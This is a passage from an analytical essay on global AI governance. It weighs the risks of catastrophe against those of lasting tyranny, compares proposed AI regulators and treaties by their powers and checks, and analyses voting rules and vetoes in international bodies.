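4. New technology could remove the other causes that have brought tyrannies down.

If a world body already existed, tyrants could take it over instead of having to conquer the world. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that totalitarian movements have taken over democracies from within and could do the same to a global institution. In a comment on Caplan's 2005 Econlib post, one reader objected that a well-planned world constitution would balance its institutions against each other, and that a would-be despot would lack both a large army and a foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another reader replied that governments already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Neither offered data. The leaders of an AI authority would still have an enemy to use as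 an excuse, since they could always claim that someone was secretly training a forbidden model.

The lack of an outside rival matters because rivals helped end the worst regimes of the twentieth century. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany after less than 13 years. Caplan argues that rivals also weaken totalitarian states in peacetime, because a state that wants to keep up with freer countries has to let its future leaders see how people there live, which weakens their loyalty to the system. A world regime would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant.

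But the Soviet Union and China changed a great deal after Stalin and Mao died, without foreign conquest. A world regime's leaders would die too, so it might also soften when power changed hands. Caplan recognises this and says the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could solve it, because a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network and instruct it to pursue the same goals for ever. That would require a system that keeps following its instructions for centuries, which nobody knows how to build.

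The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people who suffer under a bad government can now "vote with their feet", but nobody could emigrate from a world government. Many people can't escape a dictatorship today either, but those who do can publish what they know and organise opposition from abroad, which also helps the people who stayed behind.

An AI authority would have the difficult task of removing every refuge for training runs while preserving refuge for people. A researcher who fled after exposing an abuse by the authority would need a country willing to protect her and free to refuse the authority's demand for her return.

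#### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

Three estimates of the risk of totalitarianism cover different scenarios, and none is a measurement. Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, using a calculation that it describes as highly simplified. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, guesses that if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50%.

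Caplan and Bostrom disagree partly about how likely catastrophes are. Caplan wrote in 2008 that, of all the catastrophes in the book to which he had contributed, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. He thought history showed that "moderation and inaction are underrated", and that exaggerated fears of doom might persuade people to accept a world government. For someone who expects few catastrophes, even a small risk of permanent tyranny is not worth taking to prevent them. Someone who takes Bostrom's black ball seriously could accept everything Caplan writes about tyranny and still want a strong authority.

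### Whether a narrow mandate avoids the danger

One possible way to avoid both dangers is to make the authority strong in only a few areas. Bostrom stresses that his argument supports specific powers: preventing wars between great powers, stopping arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulating the most dangerous technologies. Within states, it supports policing only against acts that almost everyone condemns. The authority would need no power over trade, taxes or schools. On this view, it could stop an AI training run anywhere in the world without resembling a world government.

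Enforcing even a short list of prohibitions may require very broad surveillance. If anyone could make a bomb from glass and a battery, stopping that one act would mean watching every kitchen. The tags in Bostrom's Panopticon record everyone all the time, although the police would respond to only a tiny number of acts. A later government could use the same recordings to find its critics. Bostrom himself calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" because a tyrant would only have to switch it on.

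The surveillance must be broader when the forbidden activity is harder to see. Frontier training still needs large data centres, so inspectors can watch buildings instead of people. This makes the narrow mandate plausible, but it would become less plausible if researchers found ways to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, or if someone leaked a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it). Inspectors would then have to look inside private computers to enforce the same treaty, which would extend the authority's reach into people's lives.

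Bostrom proposes building limits into the surveillance system. Several independent parties would have to give permission before it could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice. He also argues that a system designed carefully in a calm period could prevent frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis. That is possible, but building the system early would also give a would-be tyrant more years to take it over.

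Giving an authority a narrow mandate also leaves open who controls it. Bostrom notes that his hypothesis allows for a single dominant superpower imposing the necessary measures on everyone else. The superpower could then widen its mandate whenever it wanted, and other countries would have no means of stopping it.

### Restraint without a world state

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political theorist Daniel Deudney looks for an arrangement that avoids both dangers. He argues that people need protection from anarchy, in which nobody restrains violence, and from hierarchy, in which one ruler restrains it but is free to abuse everyone else. As weapons become more destructive, states that could once live safely side by side no longer can. Deudney recommends that they accept mutual restraints without placing a ruler above them all, an order he calls "negarchy".

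His main historical example is the United States between the founding of the Union and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on each other and accepted a federal government with limited powers, but they kept their own militias. His example from the nuclear age is arms control, in which rivals limit their weapons and let each other verify compliance. For AI, this approach might mean that the United States and China inspect each other's data centres under a shared limit on training, with no international director who could give orders to either.

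The American example also shows the weakness of this approach, because the Union broke apart in 1861 and states that had kept the means to fight used them. A defender of Deudney can answer that the arrangement lasted more than seventy years and that the dispute over slavery that destroyed it was unusually deep. Mutual restraint would still be risky for AI, because it depends on the strongest states agreeing to restrain each other, and no higher body could stop one that withdrew.

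Carmen Pavel accepts more coercion. In *Divided Sovereignty* (2015), she argues that because some governments murder their own citizens or fail to protect them from mass murder, citizens have good reason to want international institutions as insurance. These institutions could act against a state when its own institutions fail. The International Criminal Court, which can try individuals for genocide and other atrocities, is an example. Pavel would limit these institutions to protecting the most basic rights and give several of them separate powers, so that none could dominate. Citizens would then divide sovereign power between national and international institutions, much as a federation divides it between two levels of government.

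On Pavel's principle, one international body might inspect data centres, another might judge whether a company had broken the rules, and a third might decide on penalties. A faction that took over the inspectorate could not punish anyone on its own. However, several bodies can delay each other, and dangerous training might finish while they argued. If one powerful state paid for all of them and chose their leaders, it could also control the whole system, even if they were formally separate. Pavel's proposal therefore needs separate budgets and appointments, for the same reason Madison wanted them for the branches of a national government.

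Deudney and Pavel disagree about whether anyone should be able to coerce a state, and the designers of an AI authority would have to choose between their views. If a government refuses to stop a dangerous training run, its rivals would learn of the refusal through mutual inspection and decide for themselves how to respond. Pavel's institutions could order penalties. They would stop more of these runs if states carried out the orders, but they would also do more damage if the wrong people controlled them.

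### Comparing the risks

An example with invented numbers makes these positions easier to compare. It assumes that a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny are equally bad and that at most one of them happens, so their probabilities can be added. Each number is the chance of one of these disasters over the same long period.

| Type of authority | Catastrophe | Tyranny | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
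| Weak | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Strong, without checks | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Strong, with checks | 3% | 2% | 5% |

The weak body prevents few catastrophes but offers little that a tyrant could use. Some risk of tyranny remains, because one state might come to dominate the world without an international body's help. The strong body without checks cuts the risk of catastrophe by four-fifths but is still the worst option. Adding checks makes it slightly slower to act, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 3%, but lowers the risk of tyranny by much more. With these numbers, the checked body is clearly the best choice.

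If the checks reduce the risk of tyranny only from 10% to 8%, the checked body's total risk becomes 11%, and the weak body is safer. The two are equally risky when the checked body's risk of tyranny is 7.1%. The case for a strong authority therefore depends on how well its checks work. A strong authority whose constitution seems sound but works badly in practice could leave the world worse off than a weak one would.

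The result also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If every risk of catastrophe were a quarter as large, the weak body's total would be 2.6% and the checked body's 2.75%, even with good checks. Someone who shares Hanson's doubts about growing vulnerability could therefore reasonably prefer the weak body. Bostrom similarly writes that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as his hypothesis is probable.

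Many people would also reject the assumption that the two disasters are equally bad. They could argue that tyranny is worse if it never ends, because survivors of a catastrophe that killed 15% of the world's population could still rebuild. With the numbers in the table, the weak body is the better choice if tyranny is more than about 3.7 times as bad as catastrophe. Human extinction would also be permanent, so someone who fears that AI could cause it has less reason to treat tyranny as worse.

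The two risks may be linked. According to Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book of the same name, Caplan claims in his chapter that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters, though in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. A strong body without checks might punish inspectors who bring bad news, and so miss dangers that a more open body would catch. If so, the 2% in the table is too low, and some checks would reduce both risks.

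## Powers and checks in the proposals for an AI regulator

If a strong authority is only as safe as its checks, anyone comparing proposals for one should read the checks as closely as the powers. It helps to ask what the body may know, forbid and enforce; who makes its decisions; who can block those decisions; who can dismiss its head; and how the arrangement ends.

In July 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, including a commission to build scientific consensus and an organisation to set standards and monitor compliance. That November, when few people had tried to write concrete proposals, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a draft moratorium. Five designs from 2023 to 2026 cover most of the range of proposals. They mainly control what others build, unlike the plan in *AGI governance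 through multi-sovereign deterrence*, where an international organisation would hold most frontier compute and coordinate development itself.

### A light agency

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman is a law professor at the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at Southampton. Both took part in the work of the UN's advisory body on AI. Their agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and give members a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not "license every model", wording that leaves open whether it might license a few. As described, the agency belongs on the second rung of the ladder, because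 its standards would have force only where governments adopted them.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, also draw on existing institutions in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. These two precedents differ greatly in strength. International inspectors visit nuclear plants under binding agreements, while the World Health Organization depends largely on governments to report outbreaks and let its experts in. An AI agency modelled on nuclear inspection would need much tighter checks on its power than one modelled on the World Health Organization.

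Chesterman and Hall want their agency to be independent and globally representative, but they give no voting rule, no way of appointing or dismissing a head, and no terms for leaving. These omissions matter little in a body that only advises, since governments can ignore advice they dislike. They would matter more if the agency began, as Chesterman and Hall suggest, with a coalition of states, scientific institutions, civil-society groups and "responsible companies". Chesterman and Hall say companies should take part in the discussion without controlling it, but this leaves undecided whether the companies would vote and whether their money could pay the staff who write the tests for their models.

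The information forum needs rules too. Reports on frontier risks might describe how to make a model help with a cyberattack, so a leak could do serious harm even if the agency had no power to give orders.

Starting with a coalition would at least stop the United States and China from holding up the whole process, which Chesterman and Hall want to avoid. Middle powers such as Singapore, France and India would have an early say. The two leading AI powers could still demand a rewrite as a condition of joining later.

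### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would check whether a state's own rules and regulators met international standards, and other states would enforce those standards by refusing imports from states without a certificate.

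If the organisation withdraws a country's certificate because its government let a company release powerful models without testing them, the country's trading partners ban goods whose supply chains include AI from that country. They may also stop selling it specialised chips.

GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares its proposed regime with the UN's civil aviation and maritime organisations. The aviation organisation audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it can't ground a plane, so national governments take action themselves. The United States, for example, stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country fails an assessment based on the organisation's standards.

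Separating the judgment from the penalty is a strong check. A faction that captured the organisation could withdraw certificates unfairly, but trade would not be affected until other governments acted on the withdrawals. The organisation would also need less access to company secrets than an inspectorate would, because its staff would mostly examine regulators.

The same separation makes the penalty unreliable. If the uncertified country were the United States, its partners would have to give up a huge range of goods. They would also have to trace AI through supply chains, since an American model might have helped design a car built in Mexico. Governments could punish a small country much more easily than a large one. A large country could also pass excellent rules and then fail to apply them to its leading company. The system would not cover military AI.

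A state that lost its certificate could lose much of its trade, so it would need a hearing before the decision and a way to appeal it. The founders would also have to keep commercial rivals from deciding each other's cases.

### Pausing and prohibiting AI development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers who used more than a set amount of compute would have to accept audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would reach the fourth rung without a powerful central staff, since each institute would remain part of its own state. But if the American institute cleared an American model and the British one objected, the network could pause development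 only if a rule let it overrule the American institute.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. Governments would first ban the most powerful models for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the ban stable, and the last phase would be to build advanced AI that stays under human control. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, renewed the call for a ban in September 2026. His paper *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

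Starting with national laws helps with control, because courts and voters in democracies can already challenge them. But it gives rival governments less assurance, since each would suspect the others of making exceptions. A time limit can add another check. If a ban lapses unless governments renew it, its supporters have to justify it again.

### A complete draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement of fifteen articles, with commentary on most of them. The institute is an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

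#### What the agreement forbids

The main limits are set in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform during training. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would not. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³. These limits are low compared with the computation used for recent models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

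A second limit, on hardware, requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Running at half its top speed in a low-precision format, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner with 16 hidden chips could therefore easily escape monitoring but would struggle to complete a forbidden run.

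Better algorithms would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen hidden chips could complete that run in a week.

The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Members may not fund, publish or teach any research that the coalition prohibits. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors from the two countries could work inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which makes this oversight look feasible. But it would extend the treaty's monitoring from data centres to people, even though the treaty's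 purpose would still be narrow.

Enforcement would start with sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or attack facilities that it believed were developing superintelligence, and the coalition's council would review the action.

#### Who controls the coalition

The agreement creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff run the system under a Director-General. The United States and China are the Council's first two members and may admit others. All the Council's proactive decisions need consensus, and either country can veto the staff's decisions. Most member states would have very little influence.

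| Decision | The United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from both must agree in writing | Must report the run in advance |
| Order a challenge inspection of a suspected site | Both must agree | Can request one |
| Find that a member broke the agreement | Both must agree | Can raise a concern |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Both must agree | No vote |
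| Set the budget | Both must agree, and both pay | No vote |
| Amend the agreement | Both must agree | Can make recommendations and attend a conference every three years |

Under these rules, the Council can't find the United States or China in breach without that country's consent. If China suspected a secret training run in Nevada, the United States could block both the inspection and a finding of breach. China would have to rely on its own intelligence, which the draft encourages. The staff must give both governments all the information it holds, and members may not interfere with each other's satellites.

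The rule for dismissing the Director-General has a similar weakness. The term is four years, renewable once, and the Council can end it early. A Director-General who secretly favoured one of the two powers could stay in office until the end of the term, because that power would block the dismissal. The other power could veto the Director-General's actions, but not a failure to act, such as overlooking suspicious data from a friendly country.

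In urgent cases, the Director-General can also change the training limits, the size of unmonitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research without waiting for the Council. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

Any member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them out of its territory. The other members may still attack it later if they find evidence of forbidden work. A right to leave on these terms would give a small state little control. The United States could probably ignore the terms, since nobody could safely force a nuclear power to dismantle its data centres.

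The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced AI, but the articles don't include this test. Either the United States or China could keep the halt in force indefinitely by refusing to change the limits.

#### The missing checks and the case for leaving them out

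The draft has no court and no assembly in which all members vote. Inspectors who refuse a training run don't have to give reasons, and companies and researchers have no right of appeal. A member state can complain, but the Council that settles the complaint consists of the two governments whose inspectors made the decision. Whistleblowers who report forbidden AI work get strong protection, including asylum, but the articles don't specify whether this protection covers employees who report abuse by the coalition's own staff.

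Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council can change the rules quickly and that no agreement will work without the United States and China. The need for both countries is hard to dispute while they lead in AI. It justifies giving them a veto over the rules that bind them, but not sole control over everyone else's training runs.

They also accept that a government could misuse parts of the system for authoritarian ends, including tracking researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build a superintelligence it could control, leaving between one and ten people with unrivalled power. This gives readers who expect such an outcome soon a good reason to accept some risk from the agreement, but the argument is much weaker for those who think it unlikely. The suggested safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and transparency, are sensible,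 but the articles would need to spell them out.

### Do stronger designs have stronger checks?

The five designs ask for very different amounts of power and put it in different hands.

| Design | What it could learn or forbid | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | Collects evidence and shared risk information; supports common standards | Governments that adopt the standards |
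| International AI Organization | Examines how states regulate AI; can refuse them a certificate | Other states, through trade bans |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits models, security and governance; can pause development | A network of national safety institutes |
| *A Narrow Path* | Keeps the most powerful models off limits for 20 years | Governments first, then international institutions |
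| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Tracks chips and researchers; bans large training runs and some research | Member states, with force as a last resort |

A comparison of the weakest and strongest designs suggests that more powerful regulators come with more written checks. Chesterman and Hall, who propose the weakest, answer none of the questions about votes, dismissal and exit, while Scher and colleagues, who propose the strongest, answer all of them. But the first proposal is a newspaper article and the second is a draft treaty, which may explain part of the difference. A newspaper article might leave out the voting rule even if it proposed a world police force.

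The draft treaty's checks also protect mainly two governments. The Director-General must give them information, answer to their Council and leave office if they agree on dismissal. This meets all three conditions for accountability to those two governments, but the conditions are mostly absent for the other members. A Brazilian company could lose a training run because a Chinese inspector refused to sign, and Brazil could neither demand an explanation nor punish the inspector. The draft specifies more control than the light agency does, but the regulator would still have much more power over most of its members than accountability to them.

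The organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues would have no means of carrying out its own penalties, which would limit its power without a long list of procedures. This limit would be harder to remove by changing the rules than a promise of good conduct. But it would disappear if member states had to apply a ban automatically whenever the organisation withdrew a certificate.

### Using market access instead of a new authority

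Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings from technology executives demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A treaty is the most obvious instrument, but it can take years, and American ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Governments can act sooner by changing the conditions for selling AI in their own markets, an approach Macron has suggested for the principles of the Paris Call.

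A group of middle powers could agree, for example, that no company may sell a frontier model to their citizens until independent evaluators have tested it, wherever the company trained it. Each country's parliament would pass its own law, and its national regulator would enforce it. There would be no international director to dismiss. A country could withdraw by repealing its law, and voters in a democracy could demand the repeal.

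Middle powers' main leverage is their markets. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. All other countries share about a tenth, half of it in the European Union. Middle powers therefore can't stop much training by switching off their own chips, but they have many of the customers for AI.

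Market access gives the group more leverage to require tests, incident reports and better security than to require a halt. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year in the group's markets. If testing costs it $1 billion, it will probably comply. If the rule requires it to abandon a model that would earn $50 billion elsewhere, it will probably leave.

Controlling market access also gives the group little power over AI that nobody sells. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that the other jurisdictions have similar exemptions. A government laboratory could train a dangerous model without access to any foreign market. A company could also keep a model for its own research, unless the group made market access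 depend on the company's conduct as a whole.

The United States could also retaliate. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* notes that the 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States. The agreement had a similar enforcement mechanism, which let countries charge a multinational extra tax if its home country taxed it too lightly. After the US Congress considered a retaliatory tax, the G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies. An AI coalition would face the same pressure, and its members' hospitals and businesses might already depend on American models.

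### Power without representation

A market coalition has no central body that could abuse its power, but it can impose rules on people who have no say in it. If most large markets require the same tests, developers everywhere will have to pass them, including those in countries that never joined. Chesterman and Hall warn that many states will import rules and tools designed elsewhere, "with no voice in their making". The objection is particularly strong in Africa and the wider Global South. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that most of these countries use frontier models rather than produce them, yet may bear a disproportionate share of the risks from fraud, cyberattacks and automated decisions.

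The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, shows how strong this kind of power can be. It has about 40 members, but around 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Banks and investors become wary of countries on its "grey list" for closer monitoring. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of national income after a listing. Most of the countries subject to listing have no vote of their own in the task force.

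A defender of a market coalition can reply that people outside it already have no say, because a few companies decide which models to release. Those people would also benefit if the companies sold the same tested model everywhere. These are good reasons to prefer the coalition to no rules, but they don't justify excluding outsiders from writing the tests.

The objection is stronger against the draft treaty, because the treaty would restrict what other countries may build as well as what they may sell. The most striking case is Taiwan, whose company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Because of Taiwan's disputed status, Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules and inspections without formally joining. The coalition would depend heavily on Taiwanese factories, but Taiwan would have no seat from which to object.

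A market coalition could answer part of the complaint by admitting any country that adopts its rules and giving outsiders seats on the committee that writes the tests. It could also pay for testing laboratories in poorer countries, so that a developer in Nairobi didn't have to send its model to Brussels. More participants would slow the work down, and members might reasonably refuse to delay an urgent test for cyberattack capabilities until everyone agreed. They would have a much weaker case for excluding outsiders from decisions about fees, paperwork or approved laboratories, where members could easily favour their own companies.

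## Voting rules and vetoes

A country that wins a seat on the committee writing AI tests will want to know how many votes a decision takes. Requiring more votes makes the new member harder to outvote, but it can also slow the committee and make it easier for any member to block a decision.

### The two costs of a decision rule

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this choice in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In one chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person who must choose a decision rule before she knows what the group will vote on.

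A member judging a voting rule has to weigh two kinds of loss. The first is the harm she can expect from decisions that others take against her wishes. It falls as more members have to agree, and reaches zero under unanimity, because she can then block anything that would hurt her. The second is the loss from bargaining, which includes the value of good agreements that never happen. It rises slowly at first, because the others can turn to someone else if one member asks for too much. It rises faster near unanimity, when they have nobody else to turn to and every member has a reason to hold out for better terms. The best rule for her is the one with the smallest total loss.

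Some invented numbers for an authority with 100 members show how this works.

| Votes required | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 67 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 85 | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Here the best rule is 67 votes. If the authority's decisions could do four times as much harm to the losers, the best rule would be 85 votes, with a total of 72. If reaching agreement were instead five times as burdensome, perhaps because a dangerous training run continues while members argue, the best rule would be 51 votes, with a total of 90.

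Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different rules for different decisions, with stricter ones where members could lose something valuable. They find nothing special about a simple majority. An AI authority might reasonably settle the format of incident reports by simple majority and require a much larger majority to close a data centre.

The theory assumes that members can't predict which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that it has little relevance to a society with permanent factions if one clearly dominates when the group writes its rules. The United States and China already know that most orders to halt training would be addressed to them, so they have good reason to demand a strict voting rule for halts, even if a looser one would be best for the members as a whole.

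A veto over the authority's orders protects a country from the authority, but not from someone else's training run. Buchanan and Tullock write that a person is safe from all harm by others only if private actions also require everyone's consent. Under that rule, every country would have a veto over every dangerous training run, which would probably end frontier training.

### How easily the Security Council can act

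The sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to calculate how much a voting rule hinders action, which he called the power of a collectivity to act:

A = w / 2ⁿ

With n members who each vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible results. A is the share of these results that pass a motion, w/2ⁿ, where w is the number of winning coalitions (groups of yes votes large enough to pass it). Leech (2002) explains in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rules* that, among rules that require at least half the votes, a simple majority gives the highest value, A = 1/2. Unanimity gives A = 1/2ⁿ, which is already less than one in a thousand for ten members.

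The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, and each permanent member has a veto. A winning coalition therefore contains all five permanent members and at least four of the other ten. The number of ways to choose four or more from ten is

210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848.

Fifteen members can vote in 32,768 ways, so A = 848 / 32,768, or 2.6%. *Squaring the circle?* (Hosli, Moody and colleagues, 2011) reports the same figure, and 2.8% for the smaller pre-1965 Council. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) judged that the original rules had nearly immobilised the Council and that enlarging it reduced its power further.

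If any nine of the fifteen members could pass a decision, there would be 9,949 winning coalitions and A would be 30.4%, almost twelve times as high. A is lower mainly because the five permanent members must all agree. All five vote yes in only one of every 32 possible combinations of votes, and at least four elected members join them in 83% of those cases. A permanent member could defeat all 848 winning coalitions by refusing, while an elected member could defeat only 84.

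These figures describe the voting rule and don't predict how often the Council will act. The calculation assumes that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. It also leaves out abstentions, so all five permanent members must vote yes, although a permanent member can actually abstain without blocking a decision. Governments rarely call a vote they expect to lose, so real votes succeed far more often than 2.6% of the time.

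If the five permanent members always voted together, A would rise to 41%, but if they formed two blocs that always opposed each other, it would fall to zero. Hosli and colleagues used General Assembly voting records from 1946 to 2002 to see which pattern was closer to reality. The United States, Britain and France tended to vote together, as did Russia and China, but the two groups tended to oppose each other. These tendencies almost cancelled out, so the Council's power to act barely changed. An AI authority might not have the same balance, because the United States and China could agree about AI either more often or less often than they do about the General Assembly's usual business.

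Smaller members can form blocs too. Gelman shows in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* that voters can gain power by joining a bloc while reducing the average voter's power. Blocs can also slow down or speed up the whole body's decisions. If the 27 governments of the European Union had to agree unanimously before casting a joint vote to halt a training run, any one of them could prevent the other 26 from voting for the halt.

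The formula also does not measure the influence members use before a vote. In 2004 France drafted a Security Council resolution on children in armed conflict, based on a UN report that listed the affected countries. Britain and Russia objected because the list included Northern Ireland and Chechnya. In private talks the members replaced "armed conflicts" with "situations of concern", and the Council then adopted the resolution unanimously, so the official record shows no veto. In an AI authority, a powerful member could similarly get its military laboratories removed from a draft rule before a vote.

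### Veto players and limits that age

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) developed a more general theory of how vetoes prevent change. He defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart. It also becomes harder when a veto player is a group whose members agree closely, because a divided group usually accepts a wider range of compromises.

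Suppose three governments can each veto changes to the legal limit on AI training, and they prefer limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. If the present limit is anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, it can't move, because one government will object to raising it and another to lowering it. Giving a veto to a fourth government that prefers 10²⁶ would make no difference, but giving it to one that prefers 10²⁸ would extend the range in which the limit can't move up to 10²⁸. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how hard the limit will be to change, unless the founders also know what the governments holding them want.

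*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes the prevailing view that political systems with more veto players are better at committing to a policy but worse at adapting it. Commitment would be valuable in an AI treaty because a government that gives up a profitable training run wants to know that the others won't lift the limit for a rival next year.

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so a government that wants looser rules could veto every update and wait. The founders could reduce this problem by writing a yearly cut to the limit into the treaty, so that members would need a vote to stop it.

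Vetoes are also hard to remove. According to *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026), two-thirds of the General Assembly must approve any change to the Security Council's voting rule, and two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must ratify it. Each of the five can therefore block the removal of its own veto. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed a Council of 25 with 11 permanent members. The paper finds that this would have spread power more widely under any voting threshold, but the proposal failed.

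Chesterman (2025) suggests that the Council's deeper problem may be the gap between what people expect of it and what its members are willing to do. If so, removing the veto would achieve less than the jump from 2.6% to 30.4% implies. Nine members could vote to stop an American training run, but they would still need someone willing to enforce the decision. Great powers have not always demanded a veto, though. In 1946 the United States wanted no veto over punishments for violating a proposed atomic-energy treaty.

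Members without a veto often want the right to leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that founding treaties are more likely to include veto rights or exit clauses when the founders differ greatly in power. Treaties that grant vetoes are also less likely to have exit clauses, which suggests that founders substitute one for the other. An AI authority could not offer exit so freely, because a country that left could host the training that the authority had banned. A small member that gave up both a veto and an easy exit would have reason to ask for another protection, such as the right to appeal to an independent court.

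### Weighted votes

States can also give some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, a member's votes depend mainly on its financial contribution. The most important decisions require 85% of the votes. The United States has more than 15%, so it can block them alone.

This gives the United States complete power to block those decisions but very little power to bring them about. Leech calculates that, under the 85% rule, every large member's power to initiate action, including America's, is close to zero. John Maynard Keynes raised a similar objection in 1943, when the United States expected to hold about a third of the votes and wanted major decisions to require four-fifths. He preferred simple majorities and warned that a small group, such as the gold-producing countries, could use the stricter rule to block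 a change that Washington wanted. The Americans kept their veto because they did not trust the new institutions, which was a reasonable choice for a country more worried about unwelcome decisions than about deadlock.

An AI authority's founders would have to decide how to weight votes, and that choice would affect which countries had a veto. If votes followed computing capacity, the United States would have about 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The United States could pass anything alone under a simple majority, and China could block a decision alone only if the threshold were above 85%. If votes followed population, India and China would each have more than 15% and the United States about 4%. Under the IMF's 85% threshold, either India or China could then block any decision alone, but the United States could not.

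Unequal votes can help bring powerful or generous members into an organisation. *Lit review of some international organisations* gives the example of ITER, an international fusion-energy project in which the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. Many of ITER's decisions still require unanimity, so the Union can't make them alone. Supporters of an "Intelsat for AGI", a joint AI project modelled on a satellite organisation, also propose weighted votes.

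The same review attributes America's absence from the International Seabed Authority to the authority's lack of weighted voting. That can be only part of the explanation, because the United States still did not join after a 1994 agreement guaranteed it a seat on the authority's council.

### Making it harder to do nothing

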